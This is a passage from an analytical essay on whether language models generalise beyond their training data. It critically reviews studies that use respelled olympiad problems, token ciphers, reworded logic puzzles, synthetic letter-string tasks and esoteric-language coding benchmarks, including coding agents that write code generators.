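| without money | parasız | pörösüz | pirisüz |

Suppose the solver has to add the ending to *iş*, "work". In the original, the answer is *işsiz*, and a solver who has seen *evsiz* can guess it because *i* resembles *e*. With the pairs kept together, *iş* becomes *uş*, and the same reasoning leads from *ovsuz* to *uşsuz*. In the last column, *iş* becomes *öş* and the right answer is *öşsöz*, but nothing suggests that *ö* should take the same ending as the *a* in *avsöz*. The exchange is still one-to-one and loses no information, but it destroys the regularity that makes the problem solvable.

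For this reason, specialists in linguistics olympiads wrote separate rules for every problem. They also kept words that give a fair clue. For example, in a problem about Taa, a language of southern Africa, many contestants had made a start by guessing that *bòkòsè* meant "box". The specialists removed the names of languages and other hints about their origin. Two medallists from the international olympiad then audited a sample of the respelled problems and found that the same steps still solved them. With up to six respelled versions of each problem, the benchmark has 6,995 items, including 1,005 in the original spelling.

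The best models scored about 0.59 on the original problems and at most 0.48 on the respelled ones, where 1 would mean that every answer was exactly right. GPT-5, which had the top score on the respelled problems, got 0.81 on the easiest level and less than 0.31 on the hardest. This means that much of what it got wrong was difficult in any spelling. Reasoning at length before answering helped a lot, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 0.30 to 0.44.

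Khouja and colleagues also calculated a stricter score that counts only a model's worst result across the six versions of each question. GPT-5 scored 0.29, which they take as a sign that its reasoning is brittle. But random slips also lower this score. A model with an independent 48% chance of answering each version of a one-part question correctly would get all six right only about 1% of the time. GPT-5's score means that it solved a fair number of questions however they were spelled, which is good evidence of a general method.

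### Knowledge of the language or memory of the answers

In a control experiment to measure how far models could get without reasoning, Khouja and colleagues asked the same questions but removed the information needed to solve them. GPT-4o still answered 8% correctly in the original spelling, including the Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales", but only 2% in the new spellings. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, fell from 5% to 3%. Respelling therefore removes most of the answers that GPT-4o could give from knowledge alone. Knowledge could help more when the examples are present, because a model that partly knows a language can use them to confirm its guesses, but the experiment didn't measure this.

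The models might also have seen the olympiad's past papers, with solutions, on the web. To test this, the researchers obtained five problems from the 2025 competition before they were published online. When these problems were respelled, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.25 to 0.20, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.25 to 0.15, GPT-4o's from 0.16 to 0.09 and o3-mini's from 0.10 to 0.08. Memorised solutions can't explain these drops, but knowledge of the languages still could. Five problems are also too few to estimate the size of the drops precisely.

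Knowledge would also explain why the drop was largest for some widely spoken languages. Scores fell by 59 points on a Japanese problem, 59 on a Finnish one and 57 on an Italian one. At the two hardest levels, languages with more speakers tended to have larger drops. If strange-looking text were the only obstacle, the number of speakers should make no difference. However, part of this pattern could arise because a model that does well on the original Japanese problem has more points to lose.

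Respelling also changes how the text splits into tokens. Khouja and colleagues tested this on Aya 23, a multilingual model, by putting dashes between the letters or giving each letter its own token. Neither change raised its scores, and they conclude that tokens alone don't explain the gap. The evidence is thin, because Aya solved only 8.7% of the original problems and 5.0% of the respelled ones with its usual tokens. Dashes lowered these scores to 5.1% and 4.5%, so the gap almost disappeared, mainly because the original problems became harder. Perhaps Aya needs the usual tokens to recognise a language it was trained on.

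### A trial with 172 people

Even a solver who knows none of the languages might find the new spellings harder to use. To estimate this effect, Khouja and colleagues recruited 172 people who spoke only English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each person had up to 45 minutes to solve one of six easy problems. Half saw the original spelling and half saw a new one. The average score was 21.7% on the original problems and 16.0% on the respelled ones.

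The paper's main text gives the drop as "5.70%", which is a difference in percentage points. Relative to the original score, people did 26% worse. On the same six problems, the models' average fell from 27.8% to 15.0%, which is 12.8 points or 46%. (The main text gives the models' averages as 45% and 37%, presumably for a different set of models, and says that reasoning models lost about as much as people did.)

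The 7.1-point difference between the models' drop (12.8 points) and the human drop (5.7) can't safely be attributed to the models' knowledge of the languages, partly because the human figure is very uncertain. The researchers' regression estimates the human drop at 5.8 points with a standard error of about 3.1, so a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly zero to 12 points. The new spellings may not have lowered people's scores at all, or may have lowered them almost as much as the models' scores.

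Guessing alone would have scored about 9%, and only half of the participants did better than that. People who can't solve a problem in either spelling score about the same on both, which pushes the average drop towards zero. The trial also used only easy problems, so we don't know how much respelling would lower people's scores on the hard ones that make up most of the benchmark.

The human and model drops may also have different causes. People spent somewhat less time on the respelled problems, and Khouja and colleagues suspect that the strange words put them off. There is no reason to expect models to lose effort by the same amount, and models have to cope with unusual tokens, which people don't. The drops were also large on different problems, though they should be large on the same ones if both came mainly from a shared difficulty with strange spelling. On the Warlpiri and Ligurian problems,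 people did slightly better with the new spelling, while the models fell by 19 and 28 points. On the Kabyle problem, people fell by 16 points and the models by 4. With about 14 people per version, these differences are noisy, but they don't support using the human drop to estimate how much of the models' drop comes from the same difficulty.

### Comparing two equally strange texts

In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of strange text with each other instead of comparing strange text with normal text. They took ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and replaced some of the tokens in both the solved examples and the test question. In the reversible version, each chosen token always had the same replacement, so "school" might become "apple" everywhere. In the irreversible version, they drew a new random replacement each time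 a chosen token appeared. Both versions replaced the same tokens and looked like nonsense, but only the reversible one had a pattern that a model could learn from the prompt, so a higher score on it than on the irreversible one is evidence of learning.

The table shows how many percentage points higher the models scored on the reversible version, with 20 solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Vocabulary replaced | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
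|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 50% | 4.8 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 60% | 7.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| HellaSwag (choose an ending) | 30% | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| WinoGrande (resolve a pronoun) | 10% | 1.8 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The average gap is about 3 points. Fang and colleagues call it consistent across four datasets and six models, including a larger Llama and one trained to follow instructions. This is true of the reviews, where every gap in the table is positive, but OLMo and Gemma showed essentially no gap on the other two tasks. More examples widened the gap on some tasks. On Amazon reviews, for instance, Llama's gap grew from 4.7 points with 5 examples to 10.1 with 50.

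The models may have learned more than a small gap suggests. Many tokens remained readable, and Gemma already classified 81% of the Amazon reviews correctly in the irreversible version, so learning the substitution could add at most 19 points. Fang and colleagues also point out that the disguise makes the tasks harder overall.

What the models learned is less clear. Suppose "love" always becomes "today". If examples containing "today" tend to have positive labels, a model can use that link to classify the next review without working out that "today" stands for "love". It would then be learning from the prompt without decoding the text. The researchers made this easier by choosing examples that contain the tokens replaced in the test question.

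The researchers looked for decoding inside Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers to show which next token each layer ranks highest. They examined the positions just before a replaced token. At first, the model ranked the original token above the replacement. After more examples of the same substitution, its deeper layers ranked the replacement higher. The irreversible version showed no such trend. This fits the idea that the model had learned the substitution. However, the replacement had also appeared repeatedly in the reversible prompt, and language models tend to give recent words a higher probability. Measuring the replacement's rank at positions where the original token would not fit would help to separate the two explanations.

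### Logically equivalent or equally hard?

Rewording a problem gives a tester less control over its difficulty than replacing its letters or tokens. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) reworded reasoning puzzles in ways that should leave the answer the same, and collected 1,108 questions in the LogiQAte benchmark. Averaged over the tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 47% relative to its original score, GPT-5's by 27% and o4-mini's by 22%. The table gives GPT-5's scores when the prompt contained no solved examples.

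| Puzzle | What the rewrite does | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | rephrases premises with negations and conditions | 98% | 56% |
| Family relations | replaces a relation with a longer chain of relatives | 52% | 45% |
| Number series | replaces digits with planet names or codes | 77% | 60% |
| Directions | adds detours that cancel out | 64% | 44% |

Borah and colleagues conclude that models rely on surface patterns and lack deep understanding, but most of these rewrites also add work, which could itself lower accuracy. In one puzzle, a person walks 5 km north and 3 km east. In the rewritten version, the person walks 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north, and ends up in the same place. Even if a model didn't rely on familiar patterns, handling each move correctly 95% of the time would let it solve 90% of two-move puzzles but only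 74% of six-move ones. Similarly, someone who reads "Jupiter Mercury Saturn" has to use the key in the prompt to turn it into 516 before looking for a pattern in the series.

Two undergraduates scored up to 99% on the original and rewritten questions, according to the paper. This suggests that the rewritten questions are solvable, but not that they are equally hard. Scores near 100% can't show a difference in difficulty without a measure of how long people take.

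Some of the rewrites are not logically equivalent to the originals. In one original puzzle, every game that sells over a million copies gets into a Top 10 list. In the rewrite, a game must sell over a million copies to get in, so a game could sell two million and still be left out. GPT-5 pointed this out and answered that the conclusion didn't follow. Borah and colleagues counted this answer as an error, although it was correct for the rewritten puzzle.

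In another puzzle, V points to a boy and calls him the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes him V's brother. In the rewrite, he is the son of the only son of V's great-grandfather's only grandson. That grandson belongs to the generation of V's parents, so his son belongs to V's generation. The boy is therefore one generation younger than V and can't be V's brother. GPT-5 answered "son", and Borah and colleagues counted that as an error too.

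These are two of the four GPT-5 errors that the paper prints, so faulty rewrites may be common, though four examples can't establish a rate. Another reason to suspect the rewrites is that, of the six main models, GPT-5 scored highest on the original logic puzzles but lowest on the rewritten ones, where even the older GPT-4o got 74%. A model that reads a faulty rewrite literally will lose marks that a less careful model can keep by guessing what the author meant.

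The researchers also found that the small model Llama 3.1 8B was 50–80% less confident in the next token in its last layers when it read rewritten questions. They interpret this as a breakdown of reasoning. But convoluted sentences are harder for any reader to predict, so confidence would probably fall even in a model that went on to solve the puzzle.

A fairer test would compare a six-move route with detours to an ordinary six-move route, and would score decoding the planets separately from solving the number series.

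## What do models show when all their training data is known?

The models in those tests were trained on text that outsiders can't inspect, so nobody could be certain which puzzles, languages or number bases it included. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model from scratch, starting with random parameters and using only examples they chose or generated. If they leave out a case, they know the model wasn't trained on it. They can then train a second model with the case included and measure how much difference it makes.

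### A world of letter strings

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a setting of this kind called DataAlchemy. Each problem gives a string of two to six letters and names the operations to apply to it. The two main operations are these:

- **Rotate** replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, as rot-13 does. APPL becomes NCCY.
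- **Move** takes the first letter to the end of the string. APPL becomes PPLA.

Most problems ask for two operations in a row. The training examples show the string after the first operation and then the answer, so the models learn to write out the intermediate step. The models trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters.

Take the string HUSP. The two lines below show a combination that one of the models had practised and another that it had not.

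- Rotate, then move: HUSP → UHFC → HFCU
- Rotate twice: HUSP → UHFC → HUSP

Zhao and colleagues asked this model to rotate HUSP twice, shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet each time. It correctly wrote UHFC for the first rotation, but then answered HFCU instead of HUSP. It had rotated the letters once and then moved the first one to the end, as in all its training examples.

The models got 100% right on combinations they had practised. The table shows their results on new combinations of practised operations.

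| Trained on | Tested on | Working correct | Answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| rotate–move, move–rotate, move–move | rotate–rotate | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–rotate, rotate–move, move–rotate | move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| rotate–move | move–rotate | 0% | 100% |
| move–rotate | rotate–move | 0% | 100% |

The 0.01% of answers that were correct were coincidences. For a string such as ANAN, rotating and moving both give NANA, so a model that applies the wrong operation still gets the right answer. Of the 456,976 possible four-letter strings, 26 (about 0.006%) have this property.

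The perfect answers in the last two rows are misleading too. Rotating changes the letters and moving changes their positions, so their order doesn't affect the result. The models applied the operations in the order used in training, which still gave the correct answer. When Zhao and colleagues added an operation that reverses the string, for which order does matter, accuracy on a swapped order fell to zero.

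Two other conditions show very little about generalisation, although they look like harder tests of it. They tested the models on an operation that was missing from training altogether. The models scored zero, but no learner could have solved these problems, because a model that has only seen "rotate" has no way to learn what the marker for "move" means. The same goes for new letters. To a model trained from scratch, the alphabet has no order, so rotating is a table of 26 separate substitutions. A model trained only on strings of the letters A to M can't work out what to do with an N.

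### New lengths and new formats

Models trained on strings of four letters failed on every string of two, three, five or six letters. One of them, asked to rotate and then move IGLLQ, answered TYYV instead of TYYDV, producing four letters as it always had in training.

The number of operations had a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on letter problems with two operations. Both models then solved all the two-operation problems but none of the one-operation problems. On three-operation problems, they scored 0% and 0.26%.

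The failures with a single operation are the clearest sign of under-generalisation in the study, because the longer task already requires everything the shorter one does. When asked to rotate AABD once, a model trained to rotate twice wrote four stray letters in its working, followed by the correct answer, NNOQ. It then rotated the string back and answered AABD.

The researchers changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question. With 5% noise, Qwen3-14B's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%, and with 30% it was close to zero. Some of this fall is unavoidable. If noise replaces a letter of the string, nobody can tell what the letter was, and if it deletes the name of an operation, the question has changed. Noise in the rest of the prompt, which leaves the problem intact, lowered accuracy less.

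### What a little extra training does

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on small amounts of data from the missing combinations. A share of about 0.015% was generally enough for the models to learn a new combination quickly. The researchers call this a "patch" and argue that it slightly widens the range of familiar cases without giving the models any general ability to reason.

This is partly right. If the share refers to the four-letter strings, 0.015% is about 70 of them. Memorising 70 answers would not help with the other 456,906 strings, so the model must have generalised by applying what it already knew about rotating and moving letters. But it may not have learned to follow whatever sequence of operations it is given, and four possible pairs were too few to test that well. The results for new arrangements of letters fit the researchers' view better. Extra training helped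 there when the new examples were very similar to the test strings, but accuracy stayed low when they differed by three edits.

### Was the failure to be expected?

In the first row of the table above, every training problem that began with "rotate" continued with "move". Two rules fit this data equally well: do whatever the second instruction says, or always move after rotating. A person would probably choose the first, knowing from experience that separate symbols usually have separate meanings. A model that starts with random parameters has no such experience, and its training never penalised the second rule.

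The study's mathematical argument doesn't show that failure was inevitable either. It gives an upper limit on the test error. If the error on each problem lies between 0 and *B*, then with probability at least 1 − δ

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the training and test distributions give to any event. When the training data contains none of the test combinations, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2*B*, but the error can never exceed *B*. The formula therefore holds whether a model solves every new combination or none.

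An earlier experiment suggests that the lack of variety in the training data was the cause. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on strings of six symbols. Each problem had five slots for operations, with five choices per slot, giving 3,125 combinations. Models that were trained on between 30 and 100 of these and wrote out their steps solved nearly all the rest. Models trained only on single operations could not combine them, and neither could models that answered without written steps, even after training on 2,000 combinations.

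One group of models failed after seeing three of the four possible combinations, while another succeeded after seeing about 3% of 3,125, so the share of combinations seen can't explain the difference. With dozens of random combinations, no operation reliably predicts the next one, so a model has to read each instruction to get the training problems right. This explanation is likely but not established, because nobody has varied only this factor in DataAlchemy.

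Goedecke's *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* makes three other objections to the first version of the study. The model had only about 600,000 parameters, which is probably too few for reasoning. The task is computation with a fixed procedure, whereas reasoning models choose between approaches and abandon wrong ones. And the study compares models to an ideal reasoner, not to people, who also do badly outside their own fields.

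The objection about size is now somewhat weaker. In the newer version, models of up to 3 billion parameters behaved much like the small ones, and the fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B got only 8.5% and 0.01% of the new combinations right. But each of these two models had just been trained on about three million very narrow examples, so the results show what such training does to a large model and leave open what Qwen3-14B would have done beforehand if someone had explained the two operations in plain English. The objection about computation is right about the word "reasoning", but deciphering a rare cipher does require following a stated procedure on a new case.

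### A replication with more variety

In November 2026, a similar experiment produced very different results. In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on strings written in an alphabet of six symbols, with five operations such as reversing the string or duplicating symbols. During training, one operation appeared only on its own, while the others appeared in chains of three and five steps. They then tested the model on chains of up to nine steps.

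| Operation practised only on its own | 3 steps | 9 steps | 9 steps, without written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 87.1% | 5.5% |
| Rotate | 96.5% | 80.1% | 9.7% |
| Deduplicate | 97.9% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 66.7% | 3.4% |

If the test chains were random, only about 13% of nine-step chains (0.8⁹) would have lacked the withheld operation, so most of the correct answers must have involved it. The worked steps restated the current string and the remaining operations, as DataAlchemy's examples did, so this format can't explain the better results. The obvious differences are the larger number of operations and the use of several chain lengths.

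The model still did worse on problems longer than those it was trained on. When Liang and colleagues trained it only on single steps, it solved 92% of three-step problems. If errors were equally likely at every step, it should have solved about 77% of nine-step problems (0.918³), but it solved 22%. Training on three-step problems raised the nine-step score to 79%, which is again less than a constant error rate would predict. Zhao and colleagues therefore seem right that unfamiliar lengths are a problem in themselves, but wrong to suggest that the ability doesn't extend beyond the training data.

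All these models learned by imitating worked examples. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and the training rewards correct answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, found that reinforcement learning taught a model to combine string operations it already knew in new ways, while next-token training on the same data did not. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, suggest that this is because a step in a worked example nearly always appears in its usual context, so a model can reproduce it without learning to use it elsewhere. In their account, trying out different solutions breaks the link between the step and that context.

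Results in mathematics are less encouraging. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69%, but the models mostly failed when a problem needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning took models from solving chains of two problems to solving chains of three to five, but only if their earlier training had included some chains. Liang and colleagues got good results from imitation alone, so the training method can't fully explain the results. In most of the successes, the model had practised combining something.

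### Learning a whole family of ciphers

A simple substitution cipher has far too many possible keys for a network to memorise. The 85-million-parameter network in *ALICE* learned a general way to solve these ciphers. It was trained on English quotations enciphered with random keys, with the spaces and punctuation left in place. The training data included each ciphertext and its solution, but not the key.

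The researchers tested how many keys the network needed to see in training to generalise to new ones. They trained copies of it on pools of 10 to 10,000 keys, keeping the number of training examples the same. The network did not generalise well with 1,000 keys but was almost perfect with 1,500. Training error alone would have been misleading, because the networks with small pools reached a low error much sooner, apparently by memorising.

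When trained with a new key for every example, the network got 1.09% of characters wrong in texts shorter than 128 characters and 0.06% in longer ones. Counting spaces and punctuation makes these error rates slightly lower. The network often made five or more errors in texts of under 30 characters, but many texts that short have no unique solution.

*ALICE* reports that the 1,500 training keys are 3.7 × 10⁻²⁴ of all possible keys. The result is less surprising than that fraction suggests, because in 1,500 random keys each letter of the alphabet stands for each other letter about 58 times. A new key is therefore a new combination of familiar pairs, much like the new combinations that Ramesh and colleagues tested. The training and test keys also came from the same random pool, and nobody tested the network on a different kind of cipher. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately removed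 one kind of problem from the training data. The network's design also helped, because it pools information from every occurrence of a symbol so that the symbol always gets the same translation.

It does show that a transformer can learn a general method for a cipher family from a limited number of examples, if those examples are varied enough to make memorising a poor strategy. Web text is much less varied. It contains a lot of rot-13 and very little of most other shifts, so it is closer to training data with three keys than to data with 1,500.

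## Do the failures persist when models can use tools?

A model that has seen only three common Caesar shifts could still handle the other 22 if it could write a short program and run it. Most of the tests described so far didn't allow this. EsoLang-Bench, the set of programming problems in obscure languages, helps show how much tool access matters, because the same research group ran it mostly without tools in March 2026 and again with tools in June.

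### Eighty problems in five obscure languages

Sharma and Chopra wrote 80 problems in four tiers of difficulty. The easiest tier includes adding two integers, and the hardest includes finding the longest increasing run of numbers hidden in a list. GPT-5.4 xhigh, an OpenAI model at its highest reasoning setting, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python. Two Chinese models each missed one.

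The models then had to solve the same problems in Brainfuck, Befunge-98, Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Unlambda has no variables, only functions applied to other functions. Each prompt contained documentation for the language and asked for only the finished program.

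The best score in any language was 11.2%, or nine problems solved in Befunge-98. The model needed up to five rounds of revision, after seeing what its program had done, to reach that score. No model solved anything beyond the easiest tier. The second tier includes applying a Caesar shift of 3, so models that could program this cipher in Python couldn't do it in any of the five languages.

The paper reports that adding three solved programs to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, although its main table implies only about 0.25. Neither figure is distinguishable from chance. One exception was an OpenAI model that went from solving two Befunge-98 problems to solving seven. Every model scored zero on Whitespace, which is odd because the paper's appendix lists the three Whitespace examples as problems from the test itself. If the scoring included them, a model could have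 got 3.8% by copying the solutions from the prompt.

In a conference abstract, Sharma and Chopra conclude that solved examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. They attribute the low scores to the languages' rarity, which they estimated from GitHub project tags. They also argue that difficulty can't be the main cause, because leading models have reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

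The Python scores show that the underlying problems weren't too hard for the models, but the languages may still have been. Rarity also explains the results poorly, since the models solved a few problems in Shakespeare, which had 11 tagged projects, and none in Whitespace, which had 125. To show that the documentation was sufficient, one of the authors used it to write working solutions to most of the problems. But the author could run and correct each attempt, while a model answering in one go could not.

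Sharma and Chopra also tried two coding agents, systems in which a model can run commands and edit files over many steps. On Brainfuck, OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the 80 problems, and Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 10. Each solved 7 in Befunge-98. According to the EsoLang-Bench website, this is about twice the accuracy of prompting alone, but still far below accuracy on mainstream languages.

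### Programs that write programs

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) tested six coding agents on the problems. It left out Unlambda because the language's interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one language in a single session, and could run code as often as it liked and reuse files from earlier problems. To solve a problem, the agent had to pass all six hidden tests with one of its three submissions.

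| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

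Repeat sessions changed these results by at most two problems out of 80. On SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test built from real bug reports in Python projects, the same six agents scored within 6.6 points of one another. Agents that look similar on everyday work therefore differed greatly in obscure languages.

The best agents often avoided writing the obscure language themselves, because even simple tasks are hard to program in a language like Brainfuck. A Brainfuck program works on a row of cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255. Its eight commands move one cell left or right, add or subtract 1, read or print a character, and begin or end a loop. To add 999 and 1, a program has to read each digit as a character, add the columns with carries, and print the result one digit at a time.

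Opus 4.6 wrote its first three Brainfuck programs by hand, and none was longer than 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two integers, and its handwritten attempt of 1,884 characters failed. It then wrote a Python program that generates Brainfuck. In such a generator, the agent can give a cell a name and set its value with one instruction. Suppose the program is at cell 2 and the agent wants to put a 3 in cell 5, which it has named "carry". The generator writes:

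`>>>[-]+++`

The three arrows move to cell 5, `[-]` counts the cell down to zero, and the plus signs add 3. The generator also records that the program is now at cell 5. An agent writing by hand has to keep track of the current cell over thousands of symbols, and a single misplaced arrow can break everything after it. The generated program for adding two integers was 24,500 characters long and passed all six tests. Opus 4.6 reused the generator for later problems. For Whitespace, it wrote a generator before attempting the first problem.

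### Taking the generators away and handing them out

Sharma and colleagues then required the two best agents to write the target language directly. On Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 went from solving 64 problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 xhigh from 79 to 29. Scores also dropped sharply on Befunge-98. For GPT-5.4 xhigh on Brainfuck, generators in other languages worked about as well as Python, solving 77 problems in JavaScript and 79 in Rust.

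The ban may make generators look more important than they are. To enforce it, the researchers removed the agents' access to the command line, which agents can also use for other things, such as running a large batch of tests. Some of the drop could come from losing those other uses.

Another experiment tested whether weaker agents could use the same strategy. Some agents received written advice based on Opus 4.6's work, such as building a generator and storing numbers as separate decimal digits. Others received the advice and helper code, which contained no solutions to the test problems. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

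| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini failed mainly because they couldn't write the necessary code, since telling them the idea hardly helped. This is convincing for Brainfuck, where the helper code included arithmetic and number printing, which most programs need and which are hardest to get right. But for Befunge-98, the appendix lists only a simulator for testing programs, and the agents already had an interpreter. It isn't clear why a second way to run code would take GPT-5.4 mini from 11 problems to 64.

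Being allowed to run code more often helped only some agents. As the limit rose from three runs per problem to unlimited runs, Opus 4.6 improved steadily in both languages, while Haiku 4.5 stayed near the bottom. Longer output didn't explain the gap between agents either, although o1-preview had used extra tokens to cope with some rare tasks. Opus 4.6 solved all of the 20 easiest Befunge-98 problems with about half as many tokens as Sonnet 4.6.

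### How the two tests differed

It is tempting to read the rise from 11.2% to 99.7% as the effect of tools, but a lot changed between March and June.

| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | five prompted models, plus two agents on two languages | six agents |
| Languages | five | four, without Unlambda |
| What they could write | for prompted models, only the finished program | any files, including generators |
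| Running code | for prompted models, none or up to five revisions | unlimited |
| Feedback | during revisions, the inputs and expected outputs of all six tests | the agent's own tests, then passes and failures on hidden ones |
| Final submissions | one | up to three |
| Work kept between problems | none for prompted models | all files from the session |
| Instructions | return only the program | test thoroughly, use every submission, take unlimited time |
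| Brainfuck documentation | commands, examples and common errors | the same, plus a warning that numbers arrive as characters |
| Reported score | average of three runs | first of three sessions |

The feedback in March was more informative in one respect, because a model could see the answers its program was supposed to produce. Nearly every other difference favored the agents in June.

The models may also have been different. The original version of the March paper attributes the 11.2% to GPT-5.2, but a May revision lists identical Brainfuck and Befunge-98 scores under GPT-5.4 xhigh. A newer model is unlikely to reproduce every score exactly, so the results can't safely be treated as a comparison of the same model with and without tools.

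The languages' rules also seem to have changed. In March, a sample solution in Shakespeare contained the line "You are 72", which is invalid under the June instructions. The March interpreter rejected any Whitespace program that contained a visible character, although both papers describe the language as ignoring such characters. Models often put formatting marks or a sentence of English around their Whitespace code, even when told not to, which was enough to make a program fail. These programs might have failed even if the interpreter had ignored visible characters, because the spaces between English words would still have counted as commands.

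### The case that the March test measured elicitation

The June results make it hard to conclude from the March scores that the leading models couldn't learn these languages, because that conclusion assumes no better procedure would have produced the right answers. Whitespace, the only language in which no model solved anything in March, had the highest scores in June. Three agents solved all 80 problems in it, and even Haiku 4.5 solved 65.

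Generators account for only part of the improvement. On Brainfuck, OpenAI's model solved at most five problems in March. In June, GPT-5.4 xhigh solved 29 when writing the language directly and 79 with generators. If the model name in the May revision is correct, more time, more testing and better instructions accounted for at least 24 of the additional problems solved, and generators and the command line for another 50.

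The June scores also weaken the argument from rarity. Brainfuck is roughly ten times as common in public code as Whitespace, yet it was the hardest or joint hardest language for five of the six agents. Whitespace, Befunge-98 and Shakespeare have commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers, while a Brainfuck programmer has to build these operations from scratch. How much a programmer has to build therefore predicts the scores better than how rare the language is.

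Some agents still did poorly under better conditions, however. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% with all the tools available, and Haiku 4.5 solved only seven Brainfuck problems with the helper code. Haiku's Whitespace score shows that it could use the test's commands and finish a session, so its Brainfuck failure is stronger evidence that it lacked something the problems required, possibly skill at building and debugging long programs rather than knowledge of Brainfuck. In March, Claude Code and Codex also had tools but solved no more than 11 problems in either language.

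### Does a workaround count as generalisation?

A critic could accept all this and still deny that the agents generalised to Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 xhigh is very good at Python, and it wrote a Python script to generate the Brainfuck code. When it had to write Brainfuck itself, it failed on 51 of 80 problems that it could solve in Python. On this view, the agents avoided the unfamiliar language, and the June scores measure how well they program in Python.

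But a generator works only if its author understands the target language. Python has no built-in support for Brainfuck, so the agent had to work out which symbols copy a cell, compare two numbers or skip a step, and get every one of these fragments right. It left the bookkeeping to Python. Human programmers do the same when they use a compiler to turn readable code into machine instructions, and the compiler's author still has to understand those instructions.

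Length alone could explain much of the failure when models write programs by hand. A model that got each symbol right 99.99% of the time would write 24,500 symbols correctly only about 9% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because handwritten programs can be much shorter than generated ones. A better test would have models write short Brainfuck fragments by hand, and would compare long handwritten Brainfuck programs with equally long ones in a familiar low-level language. If models wrote the fragments correctly and failed equally often on both kinds of long program, the problem would be length. If they failed on the fragments, that would show they don't know the language well.

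Sharma and colleagues relate their findings to the "extended mind", the philosophical idea that a notebook or other tool can form part of a person's thinking, but they use it only as a label. In practice, the answer depends on whether the question is about the model alone or an agent built on it. A model that often can't solve these problems in Brainfuck unaided can solve them as part of an agent with a command line.

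### Learning a new language from its manual

The objection about workarounds is weaker when a model writes the unfamiliar language directly. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Bridging the Knowledge Void* with Cangjie, a general-purpose language with little public code that Huawei released in June 2024. Their agent had up to 15 steps per problem to browse and search the official documentation, look up data types, run code and submit solutions to public tests. Separate private tests determined the score. The table shows the percentage of 155 short programming problems that each model solved.

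| Model | No documentation | Repeated searches of the documentation | Agent that could also run code |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3% | 47% | 63% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% | 53% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 66% | 82% |

The models must have learned a good deal of Cangjie from the documentation, since two of them could write almost none without it. This counts against the claim that material in a prompt only activates what a model already knows. Claude's 45% suggests that it had seen some Cangjie in training, so the same language can be new to one model and partly familiar to another.

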